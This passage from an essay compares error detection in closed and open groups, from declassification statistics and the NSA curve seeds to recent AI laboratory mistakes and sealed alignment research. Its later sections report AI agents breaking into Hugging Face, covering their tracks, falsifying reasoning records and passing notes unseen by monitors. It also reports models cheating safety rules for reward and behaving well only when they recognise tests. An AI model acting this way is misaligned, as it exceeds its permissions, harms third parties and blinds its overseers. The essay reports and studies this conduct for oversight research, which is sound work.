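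The comparisons also tend to overstate the size of closed research relative to open research. Many people with clearances are soldiers or office staff who do no research, and Galison left industrial scientists out of the count of open researchers. Harvard is only one university, and it buys a book once, whereas the classified total includes every new document that repeats an old secret.

His figure for yearly additions came from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the US classification system. ISOO reported about 33 million classification decisions for 2001, but fewer than 1% created a new secret. The rest applied to documents that drew on information already classified. Aftergood (2006), in *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification*, called the 2004 total of 15.6 million a record high, though it was less than half the 2001 figure, so someone must have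 changed the counting method or corrected the numbers. By 2013 agencies were reporting about 80 million decisions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has pointed out that these figures are estimates, although agencies report them to the last digit.

Even an exact count of documents would mean little. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors describe an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most of which were email replies or forwarded copies.

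Galison's page count is a weak guide to research, mainly because it includes pages of every kind, such as military orders and diplomatic reports. To correct the count of closed successes and failures, we would need the number of secret research projects and the share that contained a serious error. We can't get the number of projects from the number of pages, since a single torpedo project could fill a thousand pages. His figures make it likely that the known closed cases are a small fraction of the total, but they can't show whether the rest are better or worse.

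### What agencies choose to release

Old secrets are much easier to study than recent ones. Galison wrote that the US government had opened 1.1 billion of the 1.6 billion historically valuable pages at least 25 years old, most of them after an order by President Clinton in 1995. This may be one reason so many known cases date from the Second World War and the early Cold War. He also thought that historians and activists would have achieved little in the 1990s if industry had not demanded access too. Companies presumably wanted techniques that worked, so their pressure would have brought out more successes than failures.

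Much of the rest comes out because somebody requests it. According to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), US agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification in 2024, and 539 of them handled freedom of information requests. Outsiders can only request records they suspect exist, and they are least likely to suspect an error somebody fixed quietly.

Some governments have gone further and managed what historians write. Aldrich (2004), in *Policing the Past*, describes how British officials were planning before the war ended to hide the breaking of Enigma. They worried that historians would compare captured German, Italian and Japanese records with British ones and notice that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to have relied on spies. By July 1945 a committee had concluded that locking up the British files would not be enough, and that the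 government should tell official historians the secret and order them to keep it out of their books. The secret lasted until the early 1970s, and historians then had to rewrite much of the military history of the war.

By then officials had a new reason to care about history, because in 1968 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who had worked inside British intelligence, had published memoirs that made his former colleagues look like bunglers. Burke Trend, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, argued for an official history of wartime intelligence, an "accurate but controlled account" to help restore the services' reputation. The services feared that the full story of their poor coordination would damage it further. They considered writing a short public history to make a good impression and a longer secret one for intelligence staff to learn from. The lessons about failure would presumably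 have gone into the secret version.

Some of Aldrich's evidence doesn't fit the idea that officials publish successes and bury failures. In 1969 the diplomat Barbara Salt reviewed whether to publish more about the Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's wartime sabotage service. Her examples of good material included SOE's main agent in Italy, whom the Italians had controlled from 1941 to 1943. They could make SOE believe that ordinary accidents were its sabotage, so for two years its evidence of success was worthless. Salt thought the episode would be "instructive and entertaining". But an earlier volume on SOE in France had led to legal trouble over what it said about individuals, and officials had little enthusiasm for another. Accounts of failures usually involve identifiable people, which makes them riskier to publish even when nobody minds revealing the secret.

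The history that Trend wanted appeared in five volumes between 1979 and 1990, and academic historians praised it. Selective publication can therefore be accurate about the cases it covers, but it is less reliable for estimating how often such cases occurred. Aldrich suggests that the large releases of the 1990s also let the authorities influence what historians worked on, because researchers concentrated on the new files. Walton (2019) complains that major histories of the Cold War read as if Allied codebreakers had stopped work in 1945. The codebreakers' later successes and failures are largely missing from the record.

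Records that agencies wrote only for themselves are not neutral either. Ball's *Secret History* examines the early internal histories of the British intelligence services. According to one reviewer, it shows that these histories reflect the image the services wanted to project as much as any real attempt to learn lessons.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

A single disclosure can turn a suspected failure into a success. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help to secure much of the web. They have the form

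$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod p,$$

where p is a large prime number. The value of b came from another number, the seed, which the designers put through the hash function SHA-1. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

Nearly every value of b is secure, as far as anyone knows. But if the NSA had secretly known of a rare class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, then published that seed as if it were random. This would have been a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets its maker break the encryption. Cook notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) that the suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

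In 2014 a cryptographer asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds, and Solinas recalled making them by hashing a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that the joke was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He no longer knew the exact words, and his colleague had forgotten the details too. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding the exact words.

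In October 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, reported that an internal research version of its model Claude had solved the problem. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that it took less than half an hour and that the employee who posed the question had not mentioned the joke. The NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which it started from the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026) describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* how he confirmed the result by writing his own version of the program.

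The clock matters because it left the NSA very few seeds to choose from. Two other cryptographers had described a way to hide a weakness, but it required a choice among about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda generously assumes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed from it. That gives

$$2\times 365\times 86{,}400\times 16 \approx 10^9 \approx 2^{30}$$

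possibilities. If only about one seed in 2^70 leads to a weak curve, the chance that any of these would do so is roughly one in a trillion.

The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda suggests that the original software may have had a bug. His allowance for 16 curves covers the discrepancy.

Before October 2026, a list of closed failures could reasonably have included these curves as suspected sabotage. They now look like sound work with poor record-keeping. Reclassifying this one case would change a list of six successes and six failures to seven and five. Most specialists already trusted the curves, so the discovery affected their views less than it affected other people's opinion of the NSA. GEA-1 went the other way, from apparently sound to deliberately weak, when outsiders published its design in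 2021.

The answer is also a reason to be careful with insiders' memories. Solinas seems to have been honest, but 17 years after the event he remembered the source as a sentence when it had been a clock, and people searched for that sentence. Some of the best stories about closed groups depend on memories at least as old, including Williamson's account of looking for a flaw in Cocks's cipher.

### The least biased evidence

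The best evidence comes from designs that outsiders obtain without the owner's consent, because the owner can't choose which ones they see. When Midnight Blue extracted the TETRA ciphers from a radio, it got TEA1, which failed badly, as well as TEA2 and TEA3, which have held up. Captured wartime files have a similar advantage, but they come mainly from the losing side. The Allies captured German records, while the British kept control of their own. Some bias remains, since researchers tend to pick targets they expect to break and may not publish when they find nothing wrong.

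A complete internal audit is nearly as good. The auditors check every piece of work or a random sample, so they know how many sound results there are for each bad one. ISOO's inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents in 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. These were labelling faults, such as a missing list of sources, and ISOO did not claim the sample was random. But a weapons laboratory could similarly check its old design reports, recording when each error was made and when it was found. It could then publish the dates and keep the designs secret. The audit would still miss any error the auditors could not recognise.

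When a closed and an open group could both have found the same error, comparing the dates they found it is fairer than comparing errors in a secret torpedo with errors in a published psychology paper. But the closed group usually supplies its own date, and it has more reason to do so when it was first. IBM described its early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis only after outsiders had published the method. SHA-0 is stronger evidence because the NSA replaced it publicly three years before outsiders published their attack, so nobody has to rely on the agency's later account.

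Accident inquiries and trials can establish in detail who knew what and when, but they happen only after something has gone badly wrong. Memoirs and official histories are the most prone to selection bias, because the people who write them choose which events to include.

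## Who has found the errors of AI laboratories first

AI companies are too young to have official histories, and many of their mistakes become public within days, when the dates are still easy to check. A few recent cases are small natural experiments, because people inside and outside the company could both have noticed the same error.

### A sign error in a mathematics paper

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers reported results on 372 of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers less than a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

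One of the withdrawn papers, on a problem in algebraic geometry, has the date 18 September in its folder name, so the error probably existed inside OpenAI for at least 18 days before the release. It lasted less than one day in public. If the finder had been equally likely to notice it on any of those 19 days, the chance of noticing it on the last would be 1 in 19, or about 5%, which suggests that publication helped. But OpenAI's staff may have barely looked at the paper before the release, then found the error themselves while still checking it afterwards.

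It is unclear who found the error. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), summarises OpenAI's announcement without naming a finder. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and replacing an outdated citation. A spokesperson said the company welcomed mathematicians' reviews and would withdraw any paper it could not fix. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider repairs like these normal for research at this level.

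Five weeks after the release, the number of withdrawn papers was still three. Either the rest are nearly all sound or few people have read them closely. Mathematicians have limited time to check 722 papers released on one day, and one of them, on the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long. An association of mathematicians also responded to the release by urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. If many do, fewer people will check the papers for errors.

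### What a proof checker can replace

None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. About 45% of the 722 papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

A Lean user writes out the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a proof in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The computer checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. If a proof replaced −(a − b) with −a − b, a tired reader might not notice, but Lean would reject that step because the right answer is −a + b.

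A program can check a proof without an outside reader. The author's interests and assumptions don't affect the result, so a company can run the program in secret and get the same answer a stranger would. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now check their own papers this way. For proofs, then, a closed group can get independent checking, one of the main benefits of open criticism, without publishing anything.

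OpenAI had not finished this checking when it published. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* that the company warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have problems, and promised to fix them quickly. In effect, it left readers to do part of the checking for about 400 papers. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

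Lean does not check whether the statement in the code is the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to state this but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip would soon come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a perfectly good proof of the wrong thing.

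For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that have code (13%), the code contains no attempt to state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that the computer had checked the main result.

Comparing the two statements can take a few minutes or many weeks. The statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which Leech and colleagues think leaves little room for cheating. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and its statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.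 The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem, since a mistake in one would probably have made the theorem false.

Outsiders may lack the computing power to run the check, too. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. The author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. So a check that anyone can do in principle may still require the company's help. The checking program can also have bugs. In 2026, Lean had one that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs.

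An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean may quietly replace a bad step with a good one, leaving the mistake in the version that other mathematicians read and learn from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this kind of mismatch affects OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can reliably translate mathematical prose faithfully, though this doesn't show how often translations go wrong. If the Lean statement of a theorem is right, the theorem is true even when the written proof has a gap, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the written proof could still copy the mistake.

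As of 12 November, nobody had systematically compared the statements for OpenAI's October papers. The code was public and, as the post on Xena points out, nothing was stopping anyone. The post's author expected the papers to pass. As with the clock rules in TETRA radios, publishing the material did not by itself make anyone look at it.

### Mistakes that other mathematicians caught

Outsiders clearly came first in two earlier cases. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, whose organisers already had solutions. OpenAI first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Outside opinion of AI attempts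 at the challenge was mixed, and one person who follows AI mathematics closely told Scientific American that the models "seem to have struggled".

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results, from a newer model. Within days outside experts found that the papers had not credited earlier work they resembled, and some called this research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A proof checker can't catch this kind of error, because a proof is valid whether or not someone else had the idea first. The people most likely to notice it are those who wrote the earlier papers, and few of them work at OpenAI. The company more or less counted on them, and said of the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it hoped mathematicians would "place them in context".

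Mathematics is easier for outsiders to check, though, because a paper contains nearly everything they need, even if the model is secret. To find out whether an AI model behaves well, they have to be able to use it.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Hundreds of millions of people could look for errors in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, when OpenAI updated it on 25 April 2025. The new version was excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and agreed with users when it should have disagreed. Users soon posted examples online. By 27 April OpenAI had acknowledged a problem, and the next day it began to restore the old version.

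OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the mistake on 2 May. Before the release, the model had done well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. The managers gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which the company later called the wrong decision.

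Insiders had noticed something first, but it was too vague to stop a release. Of the four steps from error to correction, the public contributed mainly to acceptance, because a thousand people posting ridiculous examples are much harder to overrule than a few testers with a bad feeling.

The user trial was also a poor check for this error. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later suspected that this had encouraged the flattery, since people often like to be agreed with. The trial also measured, in effect, whether users liked the result, so it was open to the same bias. Similarly, the depth recorder on the Mark 14 torpedo had the same fault as the torpedo it was measuring.

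The same public that liked the model in the trial complained about it after the release. The trial measured an average, which can look fine when most people are mildly pleased and a few are appalled, but those few are enough to find an error. To use illustrative numbers, if one user in 100,000 complains, a trial with 10,000 people will probably produce no complaints, while a release to 300 million will produce about 3,000. A company can't easily get the benefit of such a large release by hiring more staff, but it could get some of it by taking its unhappiest testers more seriously.

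### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the first public warning of an incident caused by OpenAI's models came from another company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. It did not know who had sent the agent or which model the agent used, and it had reported the break-in to the police. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from the two companies' statements.

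Hugging Face, the victim, therefore went public five days before OpenAI did, but that doesn't prove that it noticed first. OpenAI wrote that it knew the cause "after investigating", which leaves open whether its own alarms or Hugging Face's announcement started the investigation. Either OpenAI's staff already knew on 16 July and took up to five days to tell the public, or a test had gone badly wrong without the people in charge of it realising.

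Neither company could have worked out the whole story alone. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI could find out what its models had been doing. To connect the two, one company had to share what it knew, either publicly or with the other. Outsiders found the errors in the mathematics papers by reviewing them, but Hugging Face found this one because it was affected by it, much as American submarine crews found the faults in their torpedoes.

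### A model that OpenAI held back

The strongest evidence for internal checking came two months later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

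Here insiders noticed the problem, their managers accepted it, and the company acted before any customer had used the model. Postponing a major product is expensive, so this case contradicts the idea that a closed organisation will always protect its plans from bad news. OpenAI also handled it better than the GPT-4o update, when testers had only a feeling to report. This time it had a failed test against a written standard, which is harder to argue with.

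The case is weak evidence about whether insiders find faults faster than outsiders, because no outsider had the model. The public might have noticed the same faults in two days, the time it took to notice GPT-4o's flattery. But deception may be much harder for users to spot than flattery, since people don't notice a successful lie. Outsiders also can't tell whether the tests found all the model's faults or only the ones they were designed to find.

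### Outsiders by invitation

AI companies have also let selected outsiders test their models. In early summer 2025, two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards to make the tests possible.

Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept them from making many false claims but also made them less useful. Each company already had tests for such problems, but it benefited from having its models examined by an outsider with different tests and no reason to be lenient.

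In the exchange, Anthropic also reported that every model it studied from either company, except OpenAI's o3, had some trouble with flattery. The companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so they may well make similar mistakes and design tests with similar gaps. Los Alamos and Livermore have the same problem when they share staff and computer codes. Anthropic and OpenAI tested models that customers were already using, so the exchange could reveal faults but came too late to prevent the models' release.

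In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. In both reviews, the outsiders could see only what the laboratory allowed. The users who complained about GPT-4o needed no permission, but they could judge the model only by the behavior they saw themselves.

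### Counting the cases

| Error | What insiders noticed | What outsiders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers were uneasy before the release | Users complained within about two days |
| Wrong answer in First Proof, February 2026 | OpenAI thought it was probably right | Mathematicians showed that it was wrong |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI had identified its models by 21 July | The victim announced the intrusion on 16 July |
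| Missing credit in ten papers, August 2026 | Apparently nothing before publication | Experts objected within days |
| Faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model failed OpenAI's tests before release | They had no access |
| Sign error, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, but OpenAI withdrew the papers within a day of publication |

Nobody can say who found the sign error, and both sides have some claim to the flattery. Of the other four errors, outsiders were first to three, assuming that OpenAI did not already know about the intrusion. This is very weak evidence that outsiders are usually first. If insiders and outsiders were equally likely to win each time, outsiders would still win at least three out of four with a probability of

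$$\frac{4+1}{2^4}=\frac{5}{16}\approx 31\%.$$

All six errors also involve the same company, so they may reflect how OpenAI works more than how AI laboratories work in general.

The list also probably omits most of the errors that companies caught internally, since they rarely publish them. People heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because it was a major product that was nearly due. If the same model had failed its tests in the spring, before anyone outside OpenAI was expecting it, the company could have retrained it without disclosing the failure.

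The flattery case is the most informative of the six because insiders and the public judged the same model, and the insiders had it first. It shows that a well-funded laboratory can overlook a fault that ordinary users notice within a weekend. But flattery is about the easiest kind of fault for ordinary users to see. They could not have noticed a fault that appeared only when the model was working unsupervised inside the company.

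## What the record predicts for sealed alignment research

Faults that users can't see matter more as companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and it is sealed when the models, data and results stay inside one organisation. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

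The seal is partial, since both companies publish some safety research and let a few outsiders test their models. But *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from July 2026, noted that the public could not buy access to the most powerful internal models and that hardly any outside safety researchers had access either. Its author expected public models to lag internal ones by three to six months.

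### The case for sealing

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can never get them back. This is a strong reason to guard the weights, but a much weaker reason to hide the results of a failed safety test, which contain no weights. Some results are dangerous in themselves, though, such as a working method for tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack.

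The second argument is that openness helps rivals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom imagined a safety method that takes six more months to build and test once the rest of the system is finished. A company with a year's lead can finish the method and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead has to choose between finishing it and staying ahead. Publishing code and ideas shrinks the lead, because rivals then differ mainly in their computing power and data. It also puts more competitors near the front, which raises the chance that one of them will go ahead without the safety method.

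Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. His argument for secrecy therefore applies mainly to the methods that make models powerful.

Knowledge that makes AI safer can be hard to separate from knowledge that makes it more powerful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, decided to keep most of its new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the calculation, so publishing a safety idea of that kind would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. Probability theory, however, was central to the invention of modern image recognition,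 although nobody developed it for that purpose. MIRI thought it could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find.

MIRI also claimed that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had been avoiding whole areas because ideas there might prove dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely when everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Cocks similarly valued that people at GCHQ could show each other half-baked ideas. MIRI expected to work considerably faster overall, though it acknowledged that it would get less useful feedback from outside scientists.

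Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* said the research had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the director, did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* repeated this verdict and put policy and communications ahead of research. In comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had also produced essentially nothing but had been the right bet.

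MIRI gave up on the programme about three years after starting it in 2017, whereas Gottlieb took nearly ten years to give up on mind control. So a closed group can admit failure fairly quickly, at least when it has no product to sell. But outside readers might have helped Soares work out which of his three explanations was right, and secrecy kept other researchers from learning from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it didn't work. The episode is weak evidence on whether secrecy caused the failure, since researchers who publish have not solved the alignment problem either.

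The last argument for sealing is that only insiders have the strongest models. This is a poor reason to keep things as they are, since outsiders lack these models only because the companies withhold them. The lack of access does hamper outsiders, who may spend months studying a fault that newer models no longer have, or miss one that appears only in a more capable system.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

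Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, once thought that openness would be bad for humanity because it would set off an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety. He explained why he had changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He now believed that the race was happening anyway and that rivals were already going about as fast as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public did. He pointed out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

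Kokotajlo predicted that, by default, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the latest system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman system that this group wrongly believed to be safe. He estimated that more openness could allow 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into studying the models and criticising the arguments for their safety.

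Kokotajlo and Bostrom both want outsiders to work on safety, and neither wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model. They disagree mainly about whether secrecy still gives anyone more time. Kokotajlo's claim that rivals can't go any faster is a guess, and it would be wrong if news of a breakthrough brought them more money or showed them which method works. But the case for sharing safety findings doesn't depend on this claim, which is about news of capabilities.

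His estimate of the benefit needs correcting because the number of people matters less than how differently they think. The table applies the formula for the effective number of checkers to 30 insiders and to groups of 300 and 30,000, using illustrative correlations.

| People checking | Worth, if r = 0.3 | Worth, if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1 independent people | 12.2 |
| 300 | 3.3 | 18.8 |
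| 30,000 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

Even a thousandfold increase in people adds almost nothing if the newcomers think like the insiders. If they lower the correlation from 0.3 to 0.05, the first 270 of them provide nearly all the benefit. However, the formula leaves out rare expertise. The attack on SIKE needed someone who knew an obscure part of geometry, and a crowd of 30,000 is more likely than a crowd of 300 to include such a person.

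### Checkers, human and artificial

Closed groups that found their errors early usually had independent checkers and quick, clear feedback. To correct those errors, they also needed findings to reach the people who depended on them, and leaders who wanted to know about mistakes. Sealed alignment research does badly on the first of these four conditions, independent checking, because insiders work for the same employer, learn the same methods and often own shares in the company. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects most of the good safety researchers to be outside the leading company when their work matters most, if only because nobody knows which company will lead. Even the leading company's own safety staff may lose access if management restricts the best model to a small secret team.

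Companies can add reviewers cheaply by having AI models check each other's work. A thousand copies of a model can read every line that an AI agent writes, which no human team could do. But copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things, so a thousand of them may catch no more errors than a few independent reviewers would. Using another company's model may help less than hoped, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A reviewer that came out of the same training as the model it checks may also have the fault it is supposed to find.

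Experience with AI reviewers has been discouraging so far. At a briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". AI reviewers are probably best at finding faults that people already know how to describe.

Openness can also reduce independence. Bostrom warned that laboratories that share code and algorithms may build similar systems with the same flaw. If every company adopted the same published safety method, a mistake in it would affect all of them at once. Companies therefore have a reason to keep some variety in their methods, which they can do while still publishing them.

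### Models that behave well when tested

Feedback about what a model can do is quick and usually clear, because the model either solves the problem or doesn't. Feedback about whether it is safe can be much worse. Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that lead a system to hide them from failures that don't. Testing works well for failures the system has no reason to hide, but a model with the other kind may behave well whenever it realises someone is testing it.

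Suppose a bad model would misbehave in a fraction m of tests if it took them for real work, but it recognises a fraction d of the tests and behaves well in those. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})=\left[1-m(1-d)\right]^n.$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being bad before it takes 100 tests. A good model always passes, while a bad one passes every test it recognises and has a 5% chance of failing each of the others (m = 5%). If a bad model would recognise none of the tests, a perfect score lowers the chance that the model is bad to less than 0.1%. If it would recognise nine in ten, the chance falls only to about 6%. If it would recognise 99 in 100, the chance is still 9.6%, so evaluators learn almost nothing from the perfect score.

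If a model recognises tests at random, running more tests can make up for the ones it recognises. When it recognises nine in ten, about 1,000 tests provide as much evidence as 100 unrecognised ones. But if it recognises every test of a certain style, more tests of that style are useless. Outsiders would help here mainly by inventing tests that the company's own staff would not think of.

Researchers have also relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step for monitors to read. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the monitors a false "cover story". After the intrusion at Hugging Face, Sam Manning of GovAI said that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. If so, the agents had partly shaped what the monitors read.

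Watching models do real work inside the company should give better feedback than tests, but only if the people watching notice what is wrong. Gioino writes that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to each other for months before the intrusion, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag this.

Chan also raised the simpler problem that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how the companies themselves use the models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted running models in internal tests without some of the safeguards they apply to the public versions. A good result for the public version of a model is weak evidence about a version without those safeguards.

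### Passing findings on, and wanting to know

If one company discovers through sealed research that a popular safety test doesn't work, its rivals may keep relying on that test, just as FEAL's designers went on building ciphers without knowing about IBM's attack. Outside developers of these tests would not find out either. A company has less reason to hide such a discovery than a better training method, since a rival's accident could harm everyone, but publishing the discovery would mean admitting that its own past results were unreliable.

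Whether leaders want to know about errors is the hardest condition to judge. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed alignment tests, good evidence that bad news can change a decision. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

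However, employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. Two dozen sources can't represent thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But if the sources are right, the companies' weakest step may be accepting bad news. Engineers at Theranos, Livermore and the Kurchatov Institute also noticed problems well before their organisations dealt with them.

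### Four kinds of error

Sealing research does little to slow the detection of errors that insiders would find first anyway. The table therefore gives the chance that insiders would find and accept a typical serious error before outsiders with the same models and information could show it to them. The percentages are rough judgements based on cases that may not be typical, and their ranking is more reliable than their exact values.

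| Kind of error | Chance that insiders are first |
|---|---|
| A wrong measurement of what a model can do | 75% |
| A formal result with an invalid proof | 90% |
| A formal result with a valid proof that does not apply to real models | 40% |
| A training bug that lowers the model's scores | 85% |
| A training bug that leaves scores alone or raises them | 40% |
| A wrong judgement that a model is safe | 25% |

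A company can measure capabilities well because it gets good feedback and wants accurate results, at least for its own use. Bostrom similarly wrote that it is presumably easier to fool oneself about an AI's safety than about its capabilities. The main exception is a test for dangerous skills, since a model might deliberately do badly on it. An evaluator who suspects this faces the same problem as one testing for safety.

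A proof checker works as well in secret as in public, so the main danger with formal results is a valid theorem about the wrong thing. A proof that an idealised AI will accept correction may depend on an assumption that no real model satisfies. Noticing such an assumption takes judgement, and people who have spent three years on a theory may not be the best judges of its assumptions.

Training bugs are mistakes in the code, data or rewards a company uses to train a model. Insiders can read the code and repeat the training, and a bug that makes the model worse shows up in its scores. But reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can produce bugs that are harder to spot because they raise the score. Mills describes models that get around safety rules when cheating earns a higher score, which looks like progress from inside the company. Outsiders may notice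 the bad behaviour first, as users did with the flattery in GPT-4o, although only insiders can trace it to its cause.

Safety judgements do worst because they combine all the difficulties. The checkers are few and similar, the model may behave well only under test, and a verdict of "unsafe" can delay a product worth billions. Insiders still get a 25% chance because they start earlier and some are looking very hard. The estimate would rise if companies learned to read a model's aims directly from its weights, because they would then rely less on its behaviour under test.

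### Arrangements between sealed and open

Companies have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares five arrangements. The last relies on a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

| Arrangement | What it improves | What it leaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside reviewers | Independence | Very little | The company decides what they see |
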